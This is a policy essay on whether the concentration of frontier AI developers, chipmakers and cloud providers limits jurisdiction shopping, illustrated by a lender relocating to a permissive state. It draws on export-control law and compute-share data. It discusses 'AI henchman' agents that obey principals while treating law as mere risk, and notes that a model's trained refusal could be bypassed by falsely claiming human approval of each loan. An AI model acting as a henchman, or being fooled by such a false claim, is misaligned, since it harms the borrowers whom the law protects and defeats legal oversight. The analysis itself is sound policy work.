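# Concentration of frontier AI providers as a limit on jurisdiction shopping

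## What is jurisdiction shopping in AI, and why might concentration limit it?

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to locate a firm, a contract or a computer so that a more permissive law applies. Shipping is the best-known case. An owner in Greece or Japan can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia, and that country's law then governs crew conditions and safety on board, although the owner, the cargo and the customers have not moved. Other states can push back because ships have to call at ports. States with busy ports inspect foreign vessels and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly.

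AI is well suited to jurisdiction shopping because a person in one country can use a model that runs in another at little extra cost. A firm whose own law forbids some use of AI might form a company elsewhere, choose a foreign law for its contracts, or rent computers in a permissive state, meaning one whose law does not restrict the activity or does not enforce the restriction. Concentration might limit this because a few companies in a few countries supply the frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available at the time), the chips and the cloud capacity. A firm can move abroad far more easily than it can change where its suppliers are based. If the suppliers' law follows their products abroad, the firm gains little by moving, just as a ship registered abroad must still meet the rules of the ports it visits.

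Suppose a lender's own country forbids automated lending agents, AI systems that assess applicants, set terms and issue loans without a human decision. The lender sets up a company in a permissive state and offers the same loans to the same borrowers over the internet. The new company has no model or data centre of its own, so it rents a US developer's model and runs it on a US company's cloud. Each loan now involves three states. The lender's own country is an importing state, one whose residents use AI that foreign firms supply. The permissive state hosts the new company. The United States is the home state of both suppliers, the place where they have their headquarters. The move makes the lending company harder for the lender's own regulator to reach, but it does not change the suppliers' ties to the United States.

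### Law-following AI and whose law it follows

The same manoeuvre threatens a proposal to build legal obedience into AI systems themselves. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, considers agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as an expert would. Such an agent carries out the instructions of a person or organisation, called its principal. A law-following agent serves its principal loyally but refuses to break the law, even when ordered to. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats a legal prohibition only as a risk to its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a search.

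O'Keefe and colleagues want regulators to test AI agents before deployment in high-stakes settings, above all in government, largely because punishment after the event is weak. Unlike a human official, an AI henchman has no fear of prosecution for following an unlawful order. Victims may struggle to detect an agent's offence or prove what caused the harm, and immunity rules shield governments from many lawsuits. The proposal prioritises the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law and does not require perfect obedience to every law. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure what private actors should have to show before deployment. A ban on automated lending would be peripheral to their proposal.

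A principal who can choose the applicable law can weaken a law-following agent without tampering with it. Suppose a lender's agent follows the law of the place where the company that deploys it is registered, and that law forbids issuing loans without a human decision. If the company moves its registration to a state that allows this, the same agent, with the same instructions, will issue the loans it used to refuse. An inspector who tested it against the new state's law would find no fault. O'Keefe and colleagues call every built-in legal constraint "a tax on the principal's goals" and for that reason expect a healthy demand for henchmen. By the same reasoning, we can expect demand for relocation, which has the added attraction of getting the forbidden result from a lawful agent.

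An agent that applied the law of the borrower's country would refuse both before and after the move. But somebody has to require developers to build it that way, and the lender's own country may have little power over a developer in the United States.

Neither O'Keefe and colleagues nor the scholars who later met to develop the idea have settled whose law an agent should follow. In the article's two worked scenarios, one about extortion and one about a political assassination, O'Keefe and colleagues assume for ease of analysis that everything happens within US jurisdiction. They mention working across jurisdictions as one of several ways henchmen could cover their tracks. One of the ten questions in their research agenda is which laws an agent should obey, but there they compare murder with jaywalking rather than one country's laws with another's. Another is how an agent should judge a doubtful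 case, and one answer they consider is that it should predict how a court would rule. They come closest to the problem of choice of law when they compare this to the work of US federal judges, who sometimes have to guess how a state's highest court would decide. They use the comparison to show which predictions an agent may not rely on (that a judge takes bribes, for instance), but they don't settle how the agent should choose the court.

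O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025. They note that tests of legal AI depend on the jurisdiction, because law and legal practice vary, and they include a case study on the law of war, but they do not discuss relocation. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, comes closer to the issue, objecting that law is a poor proxy for a society's values when legal regimes can conflict. That objection concerns the proposal's legitimacy, but there is a more practical problem when a principal picks among the conflicting regimes.

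O'Keefe and colleagues do rely on concentration for other purposes. They suggest that rules which apply before deployment may suit developers better than civilian users, because developers are far more concentrated and can absorb the cost more easily. They also point to AI chips, which regulators can detect and count, sellers can withhold, and a concentrated supply chain produces. Engineers might design chips to run only those agents certified to follow the law. Both measures would work best for the states where developers and chipmakers have their headquarters. These points come close to implying that concentration limits jurisdiction shopping, but that conclusion needs premises that the article does not defend.

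### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument from concentration runs as follows.

1. Capable AI comes from few suppliers. Anyone who wants it has to obtain a model, chips or cloud capacity from one of a small number of firms.
2. Few states govern those suppliers.
3. Those states have suitable rules and enforce them.
4. The rules follow the model abroad, so that they still apply when a customer in another country uses it.
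5. No adequate substitute lies outside those states' reach.

If all five premises hold, a principal who moves to a permissive state stays within reach of the suppliers' law and gains little. The argument needs every one of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 33 per cent. They are probably not independent, and at least one connection between them weakens the argument. Stricter enforcement by the home states makes a substitute more valuable to customers, so other firms stand to gain more by building one.

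Some of the premises could easily fail in the lender's case. Its agent reads applications and prices risk, which may not require a frontier model. If fifty firms sell models good enough for that job, the small number of frontier providers does not constrain the lender. Even a handful of suppliers would not constrain it if they were spread over many states, because the lender could choose among them based on the law that came with each. A US rule might apply only within the US, or might govern what suppliers sell but not how customers behave. The lender might also avoid the US developer altogether by buying from a provider in another country or downloading an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may run on suitable hardware.

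Another problem with the premise about suitable rules is that concentration gives power to the suppliers' home state, while the ban belongs to the lender's own country. If US law permits automated lending, the new company can comply with that law and go on lending. The ban would survive the move only if the United States adopted a similar one or required its suppliers to respect the law of the borrower's country. So a successful argument from concentration shows only that another state's law applies, and that law may be stricter or looser than the one the principal left behind, or about something else entirely.

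People who use the argument also tend to confuse two claims. The first is that most AI use now goes through suppliers bound by the law in question. Use that goes through these suppliers is *covered use*. The second is that users could not leave those suppliers even if they wanted to. Covered use that users cannot move elsewhere is *captive use*. The lender's use of AI is covered once it rents the US model, if a relevant US rule applies abroad. That use is also captive only if no model outside US control would do the job adequately.

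Which claim matters depends on whom the rule targets. Most firms take the standard product and never look for another, so a large covered share could do a good deal for ordinary commerce even if almost none of it were captive. It is much less reassuring when the target is a fraudster, or a lender whose entire business depends on the forbidden practice, because they have the most reason to leave even when leaving is difficult.

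### Earlier versions of the dispute

Lawyers debated a similar problem with the internet in the 1990s. In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that territorial law could not feasibly or legitimately govern online activity. No government had the resources to control the volume of messages crossing its borders, and a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else. If Minnesota could regulate every gambling site that its residents could open, every other state and country could do the same, and each site would fall under all the world's laws at once. To keep certain material from its citizens, a government would have to outlaw access to the network or try to impose its rules on all of it. Johnson and Post wanted states to defer to rules that the users and operators of online spaces made for themselves, except where vital local interests were at stake.

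*Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998) answered that online transactions, like phone calls and letters, connect people in one territory with people in another, and that the state where the harm falls has a legitimate interest in preventing it. Courts had long ago abandoned the idea that each cross-border transaction has a single governing law. A state may regulate a transaction because it takes place there or has significant effects there, or because the party being regulated is from there. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v California*, for example, the US Supreme Court applied US antitrust law to London reinsurers for conduct in England that English law allowed.

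Goldsmith also separated default laws, which the parties can contract around, from mandatory laws, which they cannot. The lender's loan contracts can provide that the permissive state's law governs, which may settle many questions about remedies but will not override a ban. The lender's own country can still claim the right to apply one, because the loans affect borrowers there. But when the company moves, the regulator loses its practical ability to enforce the ban, since the staff, the accounts and the computers may all be somewhere else.

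Post rejected Goldsmith's argument in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (2002), and Holland's *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace?* describes the debate among the three scholars as highly influential. Jack Goldsmith's later book with Tim Wu, *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), is more useful for AI. Goldsmith and Wu observed that a government that cannot reach a foreign website can often reach an intermediary that its residents need in order to use the site, such as an internet provider, a search engine or a card company. Control does not have to be perfect, they argued, because most people will not go to much trouble or expense to evade a rule. In the terms used above, their point was about covered use, while Johnson and Post's determined user was an early objection about captive use.

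In the cases that interested Goldsmith and Wu, the intermediary usually had a presence in the state that wanted the rule enforced. In the argument from concentration, the lender's intermediaries instead have their headquarters in the United States, which did not write the ban and may not share its purpose.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that networks often grow unevenly, leaving a few hubs with far more connections than the rest, and that several important economic networks centre on the United States and a few other states. A state can exploit such a hub to gather information or deny its adversaries access, as the United States has done in counterterrorism and in efforts against weapons proliferation. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more generally, as a condition in which an actor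 can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit hubs only if it has effective jurisdiction over them and domestic institutions and norms suited to doing so. These conditions closely match the premises that few states govern the AI suppliers and that those states have suitable rules. The match lends the argument some support, since states have used control of hubs before. But the theory is about states pursuing their own strategic advantage, so it gives no reason to expect a hub state to protect another country's borrowers.

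Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has described how a market's rules can spread without coercion of this kind, most fully in the 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. A firm that sells in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standard there. If separate versions for other markets would cost more than they save, the firm applies the strict standard everywhere. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, one of several conditions that must hold before a market's rules spread.

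A frontier model meets the condition only in part. The developer pays for training once and sells the result worldwide, so a rule about how developers train their models would probably also affect the lender's company in the permissive state. Filters, account checks and standing instructions are added after training and cost little to vary by country. If the restriction on automated lending took that form, the US developer could apply it to customers in the lender's own country but not to those in the permissive state, and the lender could avoid it by moving.

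## How concentrated are frontier models, chips and cloud capacity?

The first two premises of the argument from concentration are that capable AI comes from few suppliers and that few states govern them. The supply chain has several layers. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make chips that American companies design, with memory from South Korean and American suppliers. American companies buy most of the chips and either run their own models on them or rent them out. Some of these layers are much more concentrated than others, and different governments have power over each.

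### Machines, fabrication and memory

Lithography is the most concentrated layer. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists ASML as the only supplier. Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, and MacroPolo puts its share of all advanced chips at 90 per cent. TSMC began operating new capacity in the United States in 2025. This changes where some chips are made, but TSMC still makes them.

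TSMC also does much of the packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit. In *AI Chip Components*, the research organisation Epoch AI tracks TSMC's packaging separately from its silicon wafers because either can run short. A rival that learned to fabricate advanced chips would still have to package them. TSMC also has little spare capacity. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, found that companies planning to expand repeatedly named chip manufacturing as the bottleneck.

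High-bandwidth memory holds the data an AI chip is working on and moves it in and out quickly. The leading manufacturers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A shortage of this memory is holding back Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese factories raise production. It still expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei by 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, those figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

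Control over these layers mostly affects new supply. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments can influence who gets machines and chips, but they have little say over how people use chips already running in someone else's data centre. The lender in the earlier example never buys a chip. These layers also complicate the premise that few states govern the suppliers, because MacroPolo counts five countries on the critical path. The United States therefore cannot control the whole chain without help.

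### Chip design

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the heavy arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. All three companies are American. Huawei's share is small but growing. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

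Chips show the clearest signs of becoming less concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts third-quarter 2026 shipments of Google's accelerator, the TPU, at the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that researchers use as a common unit. That is twice the computing power shipped the quarter before. The computing power sold each quarter across all AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 26 per cent a quarter. The TPU therefore probably gained share, though one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

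Chinese buyers are meanwhile moving away from Nvidia. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. This matters more for jurisdiction shopping than Google's growth does, because a customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's no longer depends on an American supplier, as they still would with Google's.

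### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These five US companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading US hyperscalers, and their share had fallen.

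The American share of ownership is higher than 71 per cent, because that figure leaves out US companies such as xAI and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Customers could not rent all of the five companies' capacity, because Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and Google keeps about half of its capacity for its own use.

The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Chinese companies' recorded holdings were a little over 1 million out of a world total of about 20 million, adding the median estimate would raise their share to eight or nine per cent.

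The figure also excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. US export controls generally permitted such rentals when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These customers still depend on the foreign owners, who can cut them off.

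### Where the chips are

Often-cited Epoch AI figures from May 2025 put about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They relied on clusters that researchers could identify, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) warned that the Chinese numbers should be treated as lower bounds because China discloses so little information.

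Two newer Epoch measures have taken their place. The first, released in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate where chips go, and adds the chips that China makes for itself. Customs records work well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. By this measure, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The US share is rising. It was 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data.

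Customs records are least reliable where buyers have a reason to hide their purchases. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

The second measure tracks individual sites. By July 2026 it covered more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, operating or under construction, with capacity equal to about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that three of these sites were in China.

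Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to examine Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres. They estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. One site cannot show how much computing power China has in total, but their estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has enough hidden computing power to match the United States.

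### Who trains the models

Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. France, Canada, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

"Notable" is a much broader category than "frontier". The underlying database includes models for their historical significance or citations as well as their performance, and it credits a model to every country where one of its authors works. Training compute, the total computation used to train a model, is a better guide to the frontier. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses the same database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of this compute. The split between the two is less certain because the leading US developers have stopped publishing the details needed to estimate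 it.

The premise that few states govern the suppliers holds for frontier models, but those states include China. It looks stronger for chips, where China's share is much smaller. Customers have more options outside the United States for models than for advanced accelerators.

### Why published shares disagree

Published figures for China's share of AI computing range from about 5 to 18 per cent, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

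| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of identified clusters, by computing power (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Location of chips, by computing power (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Location of chips, by number of chips (何) | reported October 2026 | no figure | about 18% |
| Nationality of the chips' owner, by computing power (Epoch AI and Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |
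| Nationality of the chip vendor, by computing power (Stanford HAI) | end of 2025 | over 60% from Nvidia alone | small, from Huawei |

China has a larger share of chips than of computing power because its data centres rely more on weaker chips. If China has 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

Comparing data centres by electricity also misleads in the same direction, making Huawei's campus look about twice as large relative to OpenAI's capacity as it does when they are compared by computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the campus 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The data centres that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts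 each.

Data centre counts are an even worse measure of concentration because, as Stanford HAI warns, they ignore size. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, which puts Germany ahead of China even though Epoch AI describes Germany's role in AI clusters as marginal.

Even computing power is an imperfect unit. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100s by comparing the peak number of simple operations it can perform per second, but running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. When Epoch took these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The lender needs to run an agent, not train one, so shares of raw computing power are only a rough guide to who could supply the lender.

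### Three levels of compute sovereignty

The difference between location, owner and vendor matters for law as well as for statistics. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control over AI computing into three levels: the amount of AI computing capacity on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors whose accelerators the data centres use.

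Suppose Alibaba owns a data centre in Singapore and fills it with Nvidia chips. The data centre is Singaporean by territory, and Singapore's inspectors can enter the building. It is Chinese by ownership, because the Chinese government can give orders to Alibaba's headquarters. It is American by vendor, because the US government can restrict Nvidia's next shipment. Epoch's import database should count these chips under Singapore and its ownership data under China, while a breakdown by vendor would list them under Nvidia, and all three counts would be correct.

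If the lender rents this data centre, each of the three states has some means of interfering. Singapore or China could stop the service fairly quickly. The United States would find it harder to act against one customer through the vendor, because the chips are already in place and Nvidia may never learn what they are running. A large American share at the vendor level therefore supports the argument less than an equally large share of ownership would.

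Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show that a country's place in the AI supply chain can depend heavily on whether one counts its companies or the activity on its territory. They count nine positions held by companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one recorded activity in Switzerland itself. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection by itself establishes government control. The same caution applies to every share in the table above.

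Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu applied their levels to nine leading public cloud providers, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found that the nine providers had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI accelerators. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had equipment suitable for training models.

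*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises an earlier census that led to three named groups of countries. The "Compute North" has enough infrastructure to develop AI, the "Compute South" has infrastructure mainly for running it, and the "Compute Desert", which includes most countries, has no meaningful AI capacity.

The census covers only the public clouds of nine providers, so a country that appears to have nothing may still have private clusters or a local provider. Even so, it shows a practical limit on jurisdiction shopping, because a permissive state in the Compute Desert can register the lender's company but has little computing capacity to run the agent on. The lender would have to rent capacity in another country, where it would be subject to that country's law. The limit weakens as more states acquire data centres, although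 American companies own or operate many of those too.

### Frontier labs do not use most AI compute

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's estimated share was between 10 and 15 per cent.

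Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11 per cent of the 16 million or 14 per cent of the 12 million. Google's and Meta's shares are even harder to estimate because neither company publishes how much of its capacity goes to frontier models.

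Epoch does not fully break down the rest but lists the likely uses. Less advanced developers train and run their own language models, and various companies run open-weight ones. Meta and Google use large amounts of computing power to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. There are also models for images, biology and robotics.

This finding weakens the premise that capable AI comes from few suppliers, if "suppliers" means frontier developers. A law that bound only those five developers would miss more than half of AI computing. The finding weakens the premise less if "suppliers" means the companies that own the chips. Someone who runs an open-weight model on Amazon's cloud avoids the frontier developers but still depends on Amazon. So the premise better supports a rule that binds cloud companies than one that binds model developers, even though developers know more about what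 their models can do.

However, frontier developers' share of the activities that tempt people to move to a permissive state could be well above or below their share of chips. Choosing advertisements, for example, takes a lot of computing, but nobody needs to move to do it.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of chips will probably rise. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total has been tripling. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, if the two companies together started with 20 per cent of the total and kept growing fourfold a year, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Epoch doubts that growth on this scale could continue without a dramatic acceleration of the whole economy.

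Even that scenario would leave plenty of computing power for someone determined to avoid the two companies. The world's total would grow 243-fold in five years, so the capacity outside them would be about 60 times what it is now, even as its share fell from 80 per cent to 20. Shares are much more informative about covered use than about captive use, because a lender who wants to escape needs only enough chips for one business. Huawei's Horinger campus, about a fourteenth the size of Colossus 2, could still run a great many lending agents.

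## How does a state's law reach AI that is used abroad?

A US company can supply AI to most of the world without US law governing how its customers use it. The argument from concentration therefore depends on its fourth premise, that the home state's rules still apply when someone in another country uses the model.

International lawyers distinguish a state's authority to make rules about events abroad from its authority to enforce them. States claim authority to make such rules fairly freely, but they can mostly enforce them only within their own borders, because their officials may not search an office or seize a server in another state without that state's consent. To affect AI abroad, a state usually has to put pressure on someone it can reach at home, such as a company with its headquarters, assets or customers there.

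### Four grounds for authority

Territory is the simplest ground for jurisdiction. A state governs the data centres and offices within its borders and can control what leaves the country. Many export licences rest on this power. The exporter has to apply before shipping, and officials can refuse or attach conditions. In January 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, subject to conditions. A seller that breaks a condition risks penalties and the loss of future licences. The buyer is harder to control. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can recall a chip after export or control how its new owner uses it.

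A state may also regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities with a warrant can make a US cloud company hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Ireland. No official has to go to Ireland, because a US court can penalise the company at home. If the lender keeps its loan files with a US cloud company, US investigators could obtain them this way, but they would have no reason to look unless the lender had broken US law. The lender's own country might get the files if it had an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain does, and treated the forbidden lending as a serious crime.

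Under export law, the buyer's nationality matters as well as the seller's. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that advanced chips need a licence for any destination outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a "D:5" country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule blocks the manoeuvre that the lender tried, but only for companies from Macau or D:5 countries.

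States also claim authority over foreign conduct that has effects at home. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An EU country would therefore have a claim against the lender's new company but might struggle to collect a fine. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a US face recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

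The least familiar basis for jurisdiction is that an item was made with the state's technology. Under the US foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US export law if the chip, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. The manufacturer then needs a US licence to send the chip to a restricted buyer, even if neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the rule's worldwide scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

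A chipmaker that disobeys could lose its US equipment, software and customers. BIS can also pressure governments. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Of the four grounds, this one depends most on concentration, because chipmakers would have much less to lose by disobeying if they could buy equally good equipment made without US technology.

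### Rules for suppliers and rules for conduct

A state that can regulate AI suppliers may still not be able to stop a lender abroad from using their products. That depends on what its rules require and who must follow them. A supplier rule governs how a developer, chipmaker or cloud company builds a product or to whom it may sell. It also affects products used abroad, because the supplier has to comply before the customer receives anything. A conduct rule covers what people may do, such as how they may lend money, hire staff or watch the public, and usually applies only within the state's borders.

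Regulation B, which implements the US federal ban on credit discrimination, generally does not apply to lending outside the United States, according to its official commentary. US employment law reaches a little further. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against job discrimination did not protect an American who worked for a US oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress extended the law that year to US citizens working abroad for US-controlled employers, but a Saudi colleague in the same office would still have had no protection.

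The table applies the distinction to the lender, whose new company in a permissive state rents a US model and runs it on a US cloud. All the rules except the chip licence are hypothetical.

| US rule | Who must obey it | Effect on the lender's new company |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders in the United States may not issue loans without a human decision | US lenders | None |
| Developers must test models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release | Developers | It rents a tested model and goes on lending |
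| Companies from arms-embargoed countries need a licence for advanced chips | Chip sellers and data centres | None, unless its parent is from one of those countries |
| Developers must train models to refuse to issue loans without human approval | Developers | The model refuses |
| Cloud companies may not serve lenders that have no licence in the borrower's country | Cloud companies | It loses its cloud service if the cloud company finds out |

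Concentration helps only in the last two rows, where the supplier's duties cover the forbidden conduct or the model is trained to refuse it. In the first three, the loans would still be made even if the United States controlled every supplier in the world.

The two rules that work have drawbacks. A refusal trained into the model would also affect lenders in countries that allow automated lending. It might not stop this lender, who could falsely tell the model that a person had approved each loan, or use the model only to score applicants and have ordinary software issue the loans. The rule for cloud companies is better targeted, but it requires them to know what their customers do.

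The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose could turn many conduct rules into supplier rules at once. If the United States required developers to build agents that obey the law of the place where their actions take effect, it would not need a separate rule on lending. The agent would have to determine where the borrower was and what that country's law required. The United States would have to be willing to enforce other countries' laws through its own companies, including laws it disliked.

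The United States has already restricted suppliers in response to foreign surveillance that its own law could not forbid. In October 2019 BIS added Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies to its Entity List because of their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a licence to send US goods to companies on the list.

### Why rented access is the weak point of export law

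Export law developed to control things that move. When a foreign customer rents a chip in a data centre, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of the computation. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly took the view that a company was not exporting a program by letting foreigners use it on the company's US server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

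A Chinese company could therefore rent the chips that US law stopped it from buying. Representative Bill Huizenga objected in a House debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The weakness is legal rather than technical. Unlike a chip exporter, a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore argued that cloud access gives governments more precise control than chip sales do. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, expecting that US cloud companies would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

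### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to extend export law from chips to models in January 2025, a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that, with some exceptions, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips, or the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to anywhere in the world.

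Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 and removed the control on weights.

If the rule had survived, it would have had little effect on the lender. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights therefore does not reach ordinary users, and that it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export at all. The rule would have mattered more if the lender had wanted to run its own copy of a closed model in the permissive state.

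### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

Congress has considered closing the gap directly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it there in August.

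The US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would give the Commerce Department power to regulate "remote access", but would not ban anything by itself. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text covers any foreign person. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. Baumgartner's examples were surveillance that undermines human rights, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that evade human oversight. Automated consumer lending would be very hard to classify as such a risk.

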